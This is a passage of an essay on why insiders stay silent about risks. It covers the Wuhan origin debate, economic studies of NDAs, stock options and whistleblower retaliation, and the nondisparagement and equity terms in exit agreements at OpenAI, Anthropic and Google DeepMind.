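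Scientists outside China have tried to trace the origin of the Wuhan outbreak, as Meselson did for Sverdlovsk. In 2022 Michael Worobey and colleagues mapped the homes of 155 people who fell ill in December 2019 and found that the homes clustered around the Huanan market, which sold live wild animals. Even patients with no known link to the market lived unusually close to it. This is strong evidence that the market played a part early in the outbreak, but the Chinese authorities compiled the list of patients, and critics argue that doctors looked for cases near the market first. Meselson's team, by contrast, could check an official list against graves, autopsies and families' memories.

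In 2023 Chinese researchers briefly posted genetic data from swabs taken in the market three years earlier. Florence Débarre, a French scientist, noticed the files, and she and her colleagues downloaded them before they disappeared. They found genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in samples that also contained it. This proves that susceptible animals had been there, but not that any were infected.

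Meselson told Statecraft that a leak in Wuhan was "certainly very plausible", partly because of doubts about whether researchers had used adequate containment. The CIA said in January 2025 that it favoured a research-related origin, but with low confidence. That June the WHO's expert group on origins judged that the available evidence leaned towards an animal source, but the group could not rule out a laboratory origin. China had not given the group hundreds of early genetic sequences, full information about the animals in the market, or details of the work and safety conditions in Wuhan's laboratories. One member resigned before the report appeared and three others asked for their names to be removed. In January 2026 the United States, one of the governments most interested in the question, left the WHO.

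American rules on dangerous pathogen research have changed repeatedly since the bird flu dispute. In October 2014, three months after NIH replaced the biosecurity board's original members, the White House paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a review panel in the health department, which did not publish the reviewers' names. Anonymity may have protected the reviewers from pressure, but it also kept outsiders from checking for the kind of conflict of interest Osterholm had complained about.

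A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful, and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. They missed the deadline. Meanwhile, NIH suspended dozens of projects. Under the order, researchers who commit a violation and their institutions can lose federal funding for up to five years. The penalty gives laboratories a strong reason to avoid reckless experiments, but it also means that a scientist who unexpectedly makes a virus more dangerous has more to lose by reporting it.

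## What economists measured about silence, pay and access, 2006 to 2026

We know about Oppenheimer, Garwin and Woodruff because their disputes became famous, but nobody can count the colleagues in similar positions who said nothing. Economists have studied larger and more ordinary groups, such as employees who review their workplaces online, staff at companies that falsified their accounts, and financial analysts who need contact with managers. They measured how much contracts, pay and fear of dismissal change what people say, though none of the studies were about catastrophic risk.

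### State laws that narrowed NDAs

*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) uses survey data showing that about 57% of American workers are bound by an NDA. Employees give better reviews to employers in industries where NDAs are common. This may be because NDAs protect trade secrets, which makes firms more profitable and better to work for, or because NDAs stop unhappy employees from complaining.

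Three state laws made it possible to test this. In 2019, California and New Jersey stopped employers from using employment contracts to hide certain unlawful workplace conduct, and Illinois did the same in 2020. California's law was the broadest because it named nondisparagement agreements and applied to contracts that employees had already signed. All three states continued to protect trade secrets.

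Sockin and colleagues analysed about 3.7 million reviews from 2015 to 2021 on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers from one to five stars. Ratings in California might have changed after 2019 for many reasons, including other employment laws the state passed at the same time. The economists therefore compared ratings in industries with many NDAs to ratings in industries with few in the same state, then subtracted the corresponding difference in states that had not changed their laws.

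They estimated that ratings fell by 0.0027 stars for each percentage point of workers under an NDA. NDAs cover 70% of workers in finance and 41% in construction, so the implied fall is about 0.08 stars larger in finance than in construction (29 × 0.0027). In an average industry, with about 60% coverage, the implied fall is 0.16 stars. That is 4.7% of the average rating of 3.48 stars, equivalent to one reviewer in six taking off a star. The 0.16 figure is less certain than the 0.08 because it assumes that the laws would have changed nothing in an industry without NDAs, and the data include no such industry (construction has the lowest coverage).

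Other changes in the reviews suggest that people were speaking more freely, rather than that workplaces had got worse. The section on an employer's drawbacks grew by about 8%, while the section on its good points stayed the same length. Mentions of harassment rose by 22%, from about 2% of reviews. Among reviewers who gave three stars or fewer, the share who hid their job title fell by 23%, as one would expect if they were less afraid. In December 2018, just before California's law took effect, Glassdoor stopped letting some users hide their titles. But that change affected industries with many and few NDAs alike, so it probably doesn't explain the fall.

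The evidence from official complaints is weaker. Sexual harassment charges filed with the federal agency that handles job discrimination rose by 26% in the three states, but Sockin and colleagues could not compare industries in these data. The increase among women was not statistically significant. Complaints about workplace safety rose by an estimated 43%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The Covid-19 pandemic also began soon after the laws passed and gave employees new reasons to complain about safety.

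News coverage of NDAs peaked around the time the laws passed, and Sockin and colleagues attribute 20 to 30% of the effects on ratings and hidden job titles to that coverage. Some employees may have spoken up because they had just learned that their contract could not stop them. The effects are slightly larger in the final version of the paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Ratings fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026).

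Employees seem to have spoken to journalists more often too. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) found in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* that after states weakened NDAs, the press published more articles about the affected firms than about comparable firms elsewhere. The articles were more negative, and share prices reacted to them more strongly, which suggests that they contained new information. The increase was mostly at large employers that already received a lot of coverage. Journalists may also have become more interested in misconduct at such firms after the #MeToo movement, which had prompted the laws.

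The laws also had drawbacks. *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2026) found that startups affected by the laws hired fewer women and raised less venture capital, though they also promoted more women. Chen, Ma and Zhang think the startups saw hiring women as a greater legal risk. An employer that can't silence complaints may avoid hiring people who might make them, and an AI company could avoid hiring researchers who worry about safety for the same reason.

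### Stock options at firms that misreported

A stock option lets an employee buy a share later at a price set when the company grants the option. Suppose an employee has options on 1,000 shares at $20 each, and the shares now trade at $30, so the options would bring in $10,000. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) found in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* that share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the revelation of a fraud. If the employee exposed a fraud and the price fell by 20%, to $24, the options would bring in only $4,000, which is 60% less.

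*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined whether firms that misreported their finances granted more stock options to ordinary employees. The sample included 663 firms that faced lawsuits over misreporting between 1996 and 2011, according to Fortune (2017). The trade publication CFO reports that these firms granted ordinary employees options worth 2.49% of their shares while the misreporting went undiscovered, compared with 1.62% at similar firms. Misreporting firms that had no whistleblower granted 2.44%, which was 78% more than the 1.37% granted by those that had one. Grants fell by 32% once the misreporting stopped, according to Fortune.

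One would expect this pattern if options kept employees quiet, but firms did not grant options at random. A published response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, called the evidence "largely circumstantial". A company whose share price is rising on false figures may find options a cheap way to recruit, even if its managers never think about whistleblowers. Employees with fewer options may also have been unhappier for other reasons. The researchers could not observe what each employee knew, so they could not distinguish employees who kept quiet about a fraud from those who had never noticed it.

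The sample may also understate the effect. If options silence everyone who knows about a fraud and nobody else finds it, the firm isn't sued and doesn't enter the data.

### What happened to people who reported

Dyck and colleagues studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it. Of the frauds exposed by someone other than the company's management or board, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, 7%.

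Dyck and colleagues closely examined the cases of 27 employee whistleblowers, ten of whom stayed anonymous. Of the 17 who gave their names, 14 said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Most of these accounts come from the whistleblowers themselves, and five of the 17 had sued for wrongful dismissal. The economists could not always tell whether the company had dismissed someone for complaining or the person had complained out of anger at the dismissal. People who expected worse treatment than these 17 presumably kept quiet, so the figures may understate what a typical employee had to fear.

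Auditors were also more likely to lose a client after exposing its fraud. Companies replaced their auditor in half of the 16 cases where the auditor had exposed the fraud, compared with about 15% of cases where an employee or another outsider had. Like many outside evaluators, an auditor depends on the company it examines for both its fee and its access.

A larger study found that retaliation was about as common but did less lasting damage. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined more than 5,000 lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which pays people who expose fraud against the American government a share of the money recovered. Employees reported no retaliation in only 21% of cases, and the company fired them in more than a third. But in a comparison of up to 1,168 whistleblowers with colleagues of the same sex and similar age and position,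 the whistleblowers' income was later only about 8.6%, or $6,500 a year, lower. The expected reward of about $140,000 would cover that loss for more than 20 years.

The income figure is only a rough proxy, because Dey and colleagues did not have people's pay and instead used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. A whistleblower who lost half their salary but kept their house would appear to have lost no income. They also found that 52% of whistleblowers moved to a job at least as good as the old one, but they had career histories for only 89 people, taken from a professional networking site. Someone who never worked again may not have kept a profile there.

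Financial rewards seem to encourage people to report fraud. After appeals courts made rewards under the act more generous in some parts of the country, whistleblowers there filed 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department investigated them for longer, and slightly more ended in a settlement, so the extra lawsuits don't seem to have been mostly worthless. Dyck and colleagues had found something similar in health care, where fraud often involves government money. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there and 14% elsewhere, though the 41% figure comes from only seven cases.

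Legal protection had less visible effect. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave new protection to employees of public companies who report fraud. The share of frauds that employees exposed then fell from 18% to 13%. The drop is poor evidence that the protection failed, because the 13% figure is based on five cases and many other rules changed in the same period. But Dyck and colleagues point out that job protection is worth little if colleagues shun the whistleblower or the company goes bankrupt.

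Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) isolated the fear of dismissal more cleanly by studying substantial increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly but change nothing else about reporting a hazard. They found that after these increases, employees filed more complaints about workplace safety, and regulators found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was concentrated at firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. Benefits may rise when workplaces are changing for other reasons, but those changes would not easily explain why the effect was strongest at these firms.

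Some people stay silent because they expect nobody to act on a report, not only because they are afraid. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, issued press releases about violations only when the penalty exceeded a threshold. In *The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) compared counties where a penalty was large enough for a press release with counties in the same state where it was not. After a press release, nearby employees in the same industry sent OSHA about 15% more tips for six months, and then the effect disappeared. The 554 releases led to roughly 400 extra tips in total.

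The increase came mainly in states with strong unions, which suggests that publicity has the most effect on people who already have some protection. Heese and Leonelli found no significant increase when the press ignored a release, which makes it less likely that employees were reacting partly to the violation itself. That remains possible because more serious violations bring larger penalties.

### Analysts who lost access to managers

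Financial analysts at banks and brokerages forecast companies' profits and recommend that investors buy, hold or sell the shares. They want to talk to the companies' managers, but investor relations officers often decide which analysts can (Brown, Call et al., 2018). An analyst who recommends selling may therefore lose access to managers that rivals still have.

In 2000 the SEC adopted Regulation Fair Disclosure, which generally requires a company that tells analysts something important to tell the public too. Managers could no longer reward a friendly analyst with a private tip. But they still chose who could ask questions on earnings calls, where they discuss the company's results by phone. Everyone hears the answer, but it is most useful to the analyst who asked, because they picked the question to fill a gap in their own analysis.

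Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of management discrimination among analysts during earnings conference calls*, studied transcripts of American earnings calls from 2002 to 2005. Analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to ask a question, and those who downgraded a company lost access relative to others. Transcripts do not show who was waiting to speak, so analysts with favourable views may have tried harder to ask questions. The downgrade result partly answers this objection because it concerns analysts who changed their opinion, but they may also have lost interest in the company.

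*Casting Conference Calls* reports evidence that managers use this power to hide bad news. Firms that called disproportionately on optimistic analysts later had worse earnings surprises and corrected their accounts more often. An investor who bet against those firms and on the others would have earned up to 1.49% a month more than expected. An earlier version, *Playing Favorites*, gives the example of Sealed Air, the maker of Bubble Wrap. Eleven analysts covered the company in April 2007, but it let only a select few take part in its call. Investors who heard only friendly questions might have concluded that no analyst was worried.

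All of Mayew's calls took place after the SEC's rule, so they show that favouritism continued but not whether it declined. The rule's supporters hoped that analysts would become more independent and expose more fraud, while opponents feared that analysts would stop investigating. Dyck and colleagues found almost no change, with analysts exposing 14% of the frauds that ended before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 and 13% of those that ended later. This is a rough test because the rule had already applied for almost two years when the Act passed.

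These studies measure the penalty for criticism better than they measure the silence it causes, because an analyst who softens a recommendation to stay on good terms with managers looks just like one who is sincerely optimistic. One hint of such silence is that half of the analysts who exposed a fraud held a top ranking in a magazine's annual list, compared with 10% of other analysts covering the same companies. Like the eminent physicists who defended Oppenheimer, they were probably secure enough to risk making enemies.

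### What surveys of insiders can show

Surveys can reach people who never complained, but the results depend on who answers. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, employees who had filed a formal dissent were far more pessimistic about the consequences than the staff as a whole. Heese and Leonelli cite a survey of almost 4,000 employees in which 59% believed that someone would reveal their identity even if they reported a problem anonymously. Those employees may not trust an anonymous survey either.

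There is less evidence about AI companies. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student, mentions an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic said they worried about their employers' approach to AI. He does not say how many people were invited or what share replied, and employees who worry about their company's approach may still feel free to criticise it.

Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 employees, 100 reply, and 60 of them say they are afraid to raise concerns. The true share could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 900 are afraid, to 96%, if all of them are. Angry employees may be more likely to reply, which would make the survey's 60% too high, but frightened employees may be less likely to, which would make it too low. Following up with a random sample of the people who didn't reply, through an organisation their employer doesn't control, would help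 more than a larger survey with the same response rate, which would have the same problem.

### Warnings about events that have not happened

Economists can study fraud because they eventually learn, at least roughly, which accusations were right. Dyck and colleagues excluded lawsuits that judges had dismissed or companies had settled for less than $3 million. They still could not prove that each remaining case was a fraud, because companies rarely admit guilt when they settle. Safety complaints are quicker to check because an inspector can visit the factory.

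A warning about a catastrophe is much harder to check. Suppose an expert thinks a technology has a 5% chance of causing a disaster in the next ten years, and the company thinks the chance is 0.1%. Even if the expert is right, the ten years will probably pass without a disaster. Someone who first thought the two estimates equally likely to be correct should then still give the expert's estimate a probability of about 49%, but the company will be able to say that the expert raised a false alarm.

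This makes some remedies for fraud hard to copy. The False Claims Act pays whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, but a warning that prevents a disaster recovers none. Rewards seem to have brought out mostly good reports of fraud, but they might not do the same for warnings of disaster. A fraud claim needs evidence that will survive an investigation, whereas a confident prediction of disaster may go unrefuted for decades. The laws that narrowed NDAs also offer limited help, because they covered unlawful conduct, and building something dangerous is often legal.

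The personal losses from speaking are more comparable. Losing a job or valuable shares hurts whether the warning concerns false accounts or an unsafe reactor, though the amounts may differ greatly. The average whistleblower in Dey and colleagues' study lost about $6,500 a year, while one OpenAI employee's equity, which the company at first tied to a nondisparagement agreement, was worth about $1.7 million according to Gantt. A sought-after AI researcher may find another job more easily than a hospital billing clerk, but specialists such as Woodruff are easier to identify than Glassdoor reviewers.

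The research on fraud applies most directly to the factual claims within a warning. Nobody can prove today that an AI system will escape control in five years, but an investigator can find out whether the company ran the safety test it described and reported the result accurately. Woodruff's complaint about the X-ray laser was partly about facts that could be checked. Whether the weapon would ever work was a matter of judgement, but anyone with access to the measurements could compare them with what Teller had told the White House.

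## Exit agreements and equity at AI companies, 2020 to 2026

Until 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, claimed it could take back equity from departing staff, who held much of their pay in that form. The Atomic Energy Commission could cut an article or revoke a clearance, but it had no comparable power over wages it had already paid. Other AI companies relied on reviewing papers before publication and on clauses in employment and severance contracts.

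### Why four researchers left

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from training text. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She set conditions for doing so and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately. Gebru says she was fired. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper had arrived one day before its deadline instead of two weeks before, and that it had ignored recent work on reducing energy use and bias. Those are fair criticisms, but editors usually handle them by asking for revisions.

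Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, after she ran a program to search her email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. The company said she had moved confidential documents outside it. The paper appeared the next month and became famous, so Google's review did not keep the argument from the public. Researchers who stayed could see that the team's two leaders had lost their jobs over the dispute.

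Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks that modern AI uses, left Google in May 2023 without any such dispute. He wrote that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had acted very responsibly. He was 75 and ready to retire. He had also recently become more worried, having previously thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away. His warnings therefore came partly from this change of mind and partly from being freer to speak after he left. No one had threatened him, and by his own account he had held back out of consideration for his employer.

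Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AI able to do anything a human can) until he left in October 2024. He said the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he could not publish on all the subjects he thought important. Brundage considered some limits reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's publication policies, so he is a more persuasive witness than a critic who objects to any review. He also thought people would trust him more if he were independent. OpenAI offered to support his new work with money and early access to models, but he hesitated because accepting might compromise that independence.

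### What OpenAI asked people to sign

OpenAI paid staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. Staff held these units through a chain of companies, and the operating agreement of one of them, Aestas, LLC (2023), set out what happened when someone left. Unvested units lapsed, as they do at most companies. Vested units would also be "cancelled and reduced to zero" unless the person signed "a general release of claims" within 60 days.

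A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events, so someone who read the operating agreement on joining could reasonably have expected to sign nothing more. A leaked exit letter and release from OpenAI (2024) show what the company actually presented to departing employees.

Suppose a researcher left on 1 March with vested units worth $1 million. OpenAI reminded her by letter that she had 60 days, until 30 April, to sign a release or lose them. But the release became void if she did not sign it within seven days of receiving it, so if she spent two weeks finding a lawyer, she would have to ask OpenAI for another copy. The company extended the deadline for people who asked, but she could not count on an extension.

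In return for signing, she would "retain" her vested units, so OpenAI was offering her something she had already earned. In an ordinary severance agreement, the company offers extra money for a departing employee's promises, and an employee who refuses is no worse off than before.

The nondisparagement clause barred the former employee from making "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements to any third party in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". It also covered statements about the company's officers, directors, equity holders and affiliates, and had no end date. Her lawyer might argue that a sober warning about safety was calculated to inform the public, not to harm the company. But if OpenAI proved a breach, it could recover her units, worth $1 million, and its legal fees. A private arbitrator would hear the dispute.

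Another clause made the agreement secret. She could describe its terms to her lawyer, accountant, tax adviser and immediate family, but would be liable if any of them repeated what she said. There were exceptions for legal orders, some labour rights and disclosures about sexual harassment or abuse. The secrecy misled outsiders more than any other part of the agreement, because OpenAI's former staff could not tell them about the threat they were under. The council in the reactor example similarly underestimated the danger because it did not know that its engineer was under threat.

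The release also listed the information former employees had to keep confidential, including "policies", "staffing" and "practices" as well as computer code. A former employee who said that a safety team had lost half its people might have disclosed confidential information about staffing.

OpenAI also had a power that did not depend on the release, because the Aestas agreement barred anyone from transferring units without the company's consent. Staff normally sold their units through tender offers, occasional sales in which the company let investors buy from employees. Kelsey Piper, the *Vox* journalist who exposed the exit terms, reported that when a former employee challenged the threat of cancellation, OpenAI warned instead that people who refused to sign could not take part in future sales. They would keep their units but might have to wait indefinitely to sell them.

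A court might have refused to enforce some of these terms. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that employers broke the law merely by offering most non-managerial workers a severance agreement with broad nondisparagement and confidentiality clauses. OpenAI's release included an exception for rights under labour law, so the company could argue that it complied. An employee would have needed time and money to settle the question.

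### Kokotajlo refuses

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He declined to sign the release, though he expected this to cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Gantt reports that the equity was worth $1.7 million, so losing it would have left his family with about $300,000.

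Kokotajlo said he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, although he was not yet sure what he would say. His uncertainty makes the sacrifice more remarkable, but it also shows why so many people signed. Someone leaving had to weigh a certain, large and immediate loss against the value of criticisms they might never want to make. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, as almost any technology worker would be.

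Piper published her first article on 17 May 2024. According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, she reported that the exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed violated it. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He apologised for the provision and said he "did not know this was happening" and should have.

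Days later, *Vox* published leaked documents that made this harder to believe. Gizmodo reported that they showed Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. Altman had signed the 2023 incorporation documents, and the leaked exit papers carried the names of the chief operating officer, the general counsel and the head of personnel. Chief executives sometimes sign long agreements without reading them, so Altman's signature does not prove that he knew. But the people running departures must have known, because they sent the seven-day deadlines. OpenAI said it had begun correcting its paperwork about a month before the story broke, but at least one document with the old terms was dated 29 April.

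OpenAI's statement that it never cancelled vested equity may well be true, but it does not show that the threat was harmless, since a company has no need to carry out a threat that everyone obeys. If a former employee with $1.7 million at stake thought there was just a 5% chance of losing it over a critical post, the expected cost of posting would be $85,000. Few people would pay that much to post on social media.

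Later in May OpenAI wrote to former employees, promising not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and releasing them from nondisparagement obligations "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A mutual clause also stops the company from criticising the employee, so OpenAI had a reason not to cancel it unilaterally. But senior employees with lawyers were the most likely to have negotiated such clauses, and they probably also knew the most. OpenAI did not say how many mutual clauses there were, or why it could not offer to end them by agreement.

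The letters contained nothing binding about share sales. Former staff also learned that OpenAI's rules had let it cap their sales at $2 million in some offers, while the cap for current employees was $10 million. In June the company said it would treat both groups alike.

### What former staff said afterwards

OpenAI's release of former staff from restrictions in their exit agreements freed many people at once, like the changes in state law that Sockin and colleagues studied. No one has counted the former staff's public statements before and after the release, but a few cases are well documented.

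Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left OpenAI in 2023, said after being released from his exit agreement that he had signed it only to avoid losing his vested equity. The threat of that loss had therefore kept him silent about the agreement. William Saunders, who had worked on controlling future AI systems, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when people asked why. That July he said that he had not wanted to work for the "Titanic of AI". In September he told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods, security flaws at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models. This claim was much more specific than anything he had said in February, and it could be checked against the company's records.

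Kokotajlo's case helps to show how much of this change came from the release, because he had never signed and yet he too became blunter. In April he was unsure what to say. In June he told the *New York Times* that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first, as quoted in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* By August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate that nearly half of the staff who worked on the long-term risks of powerful AI had left within months. A release cannot explain his greater frankness. Journalists were now calling, former colleagues were speaking too, and he had had time to think, all of which may also have encouraged Saunders.

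Jan Leike had led OpenAI's work on controlling systems smarter than people. In May 2024, two days after announcing his resignation, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had not yet released any former employees from their exit terms. The terms therefore did not stop everyone who left from criticizing the company, although Leike had the standing to get another good job and found one within days.

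The clearest effect of the agreements was to keep former staff from discussing them. For years former staff said almost nothing about them publicly, but several described them within weeks of Kokotajlo's refusal to sign. The evidence that the terms suppressed warnings about catastrophe is weaker, because most people who left have never said anything alarming, before or after they were released from the terms, and some may have nothing alarming to say.

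### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to accept four principles:

- A company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or retaliate against critics by withholding vested economic benefits.
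- It should set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to report risks to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
- It should support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise such concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets.
- It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

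The last principle is the most contentious. An employee would decide when the other processes had failed, and one who judged wrongly might publish something dangerous or commercially valuable. The signers said that employees should disclose only what was necessary and use an adequate anonymous process where one existed. But a company could hardly promise to tolerate a leak it had not seen. A company gives up much less under the first principle, since it can drop nondisparagement clauses and still sue anyone who publishes its code.

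Current OpenAI employees seem to have felt less safe signing openly than former ones. All four current employees signed anonymously, while five of the seven former ones gave their names. Neel Nanda, the only current Google DeepMind employee to sign, also gave his name. These numbers are tiny, and OpenAI staff had more reason to stay anonymous because their company was the main target.

Platformer asked in its headline what the whistleblowers were not saying. The criticism was partly fair, because the letter named no incident. This was partly because confidentiality agreements still covered the details, but those agreements also make it impossible for a reader to tell a cautious insider from one who has no details. Kokotajlo did give the *Times* one checkable claim, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a joint safety board. Microsoft first denied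 this and then confirmed it. OpenAI responded to the letter by saying that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that staff already had an anonymous hotline. An internal hotline would not meet the letter's second principle, because the company would choose who answered it.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC, the American financial regulator. They alleged that the company's agreements discouraged staff from reporting to regulators, required them to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to the government, and made them give up their right to whistleblower rewards. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits any action to impede a person from telling the commission about a possible violation of securities law, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private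 companies as well as listed ones.

The leaked release supports some of these allegations more than others. Its terms allowed employees to give information to state and federal agencies, including the SEC, but required them to waive "any monetary or other recovery" from a resulting case. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for separation agreements that allowed employees to file reports but made them give up whistleblower awards. OpenAI's clause looks similar. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what it collects in cases where penalties exceed $1 million, and the False Claims Act studies suggest that such rewards lead to useful reports.

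The complaint may also have relied on agreements that have not leaked. OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed nondisparagement terms from its exit papers. Even if the whistleblowers had won completely, the result would have helped only people reporting securities violations. A warning that a future model might escape human control would qualify only if the company had misled investors about that risk.

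### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had also used nondisparagement clauses, but without threatening equity. In July 2024, after an online critic raised the clauses, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He conceded that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and said the company had been removing the clauses since June, a few weeks after the OpenAI scandal.

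McCandlish said that anyone who had signed could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could reveal them. That October the company added a similar commitment to its safety policy. The harm was probably smaller than at OpenAI, because a person who refused Anthropic's terms lost a severance payment but kept the shares they had earned. But the secrecy had the same effect on outsiders, who could not tell which former employees were free to criticise the company. The promise also covers only safety concerns, so it protects a person who calls the managers careless only if Anthropic agrees that carelessness is a safety concern.

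### Lifetime clauses at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, put its restriction in the contracts that staff signed when they joined. It attracted little attention until October 2026, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently and came to object to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Her case matters here because she publicly defied a clause that could equally have applied to a colleague with evidence about a dangerous model, although she was not warning of a future catastrophe herself and her project gave her no special knowledge of the military projects.

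Other British employees then checked their contracts and found similar terms. The *Washington Post* reported on 3 November that the clauses barred them for life from criticising Google. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens joined an internal discussion and that some of them compared the situation to Orwell's *1984*. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) notes that no one has disclosed how many employees have such a clause.

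In response, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left, and a spokesperson said that new contracts no longer applied it after employment ended. However, Google had not changed the old contracts, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google also said it had always encouraged "an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

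The promise offers some protection, because a court would probably look unfavourably on a company that broke it. But a later executive could interpret it more narrowly, and it does not help current employees. One employee told the *Post* that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". The clause may instead have been standard wording that no one had reconsidered. In either case, an employee reading the contract would see a lifetime ban, and Google would lose almost nothing by deleting it from old contracts if it did not intend to use it.

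Under British law, a contract, including an exit agreement, cannot prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can include a report of a likely danger to health or safety. But a worker who goes to a newspaper must meet stricter conditions than one who tells a regulator. For example, they may have to show that they had already raised substantially the same matter with their employer or reasonably feared retaliation. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of disaster within ten years could not be sure of meeting those conditions.

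Liguori said in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) that there is a difference between "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries". Her experience supports this so far, since Google has said it won't enforce the clause against employees who leave. Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, also criticises the company's Pentagon deal at length and names the executives he lobbied against it. But he appears to have worked in California and may have had a different contract. Nobody knows how many colleagues read the same clause and kept quiet.

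### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have better reasons for secrecy than most employers. A rival that obtained the numerical weights of a frontier model could run the model without paying to train it, and a hostile state that obtained them could remove the model's safeguards. Safety work also produces secrets, such as a list of prompts that make a model explain how to culture a pathogen. An employee who published that list to prove the danger was real would increase the danger.

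According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, which relies on Leopold Aschenbrenner's own account, OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for leaking. He had written an internal memo about what he saw as weak security and had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign. He said the supposed leak was a planning document that he had shared with outside researchers after removing sensitive material. It would be alarming if OpenAI were too lax about secrets or used secrecy to punish a critic, but outsiders can't tell whether either is true.

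Confidentiality also helps managers get frank assessments from their engineers, an argument Judge Wilkey made about presidents and their advisers. An employee who sees one failed test may not know that another team has already fixed the problem.

The need to protect secrets from rivals supports nondisclosure agreements but does little to support nondisparagement agreements, because a former employee's opinion that a company is careless is no use to its rivals. Companies usually defend nondisparagement clauses as a way for both sides to end a dispute without insulting each other afterwards. This is reasonable when a company pays compensation to settle a dispute, but it is a weak justification for a lifelong ban on every departing employee who wants to keep what they have earned. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all continued to protect their secrets after narrowing their nondisparagement terms,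 which suggests that they had not needed the broader terms to do so.

### Equity without a gagging clause

Equity can make people cautious even if every contract allows them to speak. The studies of stock options at firms that misreported their finances are consistent with this.

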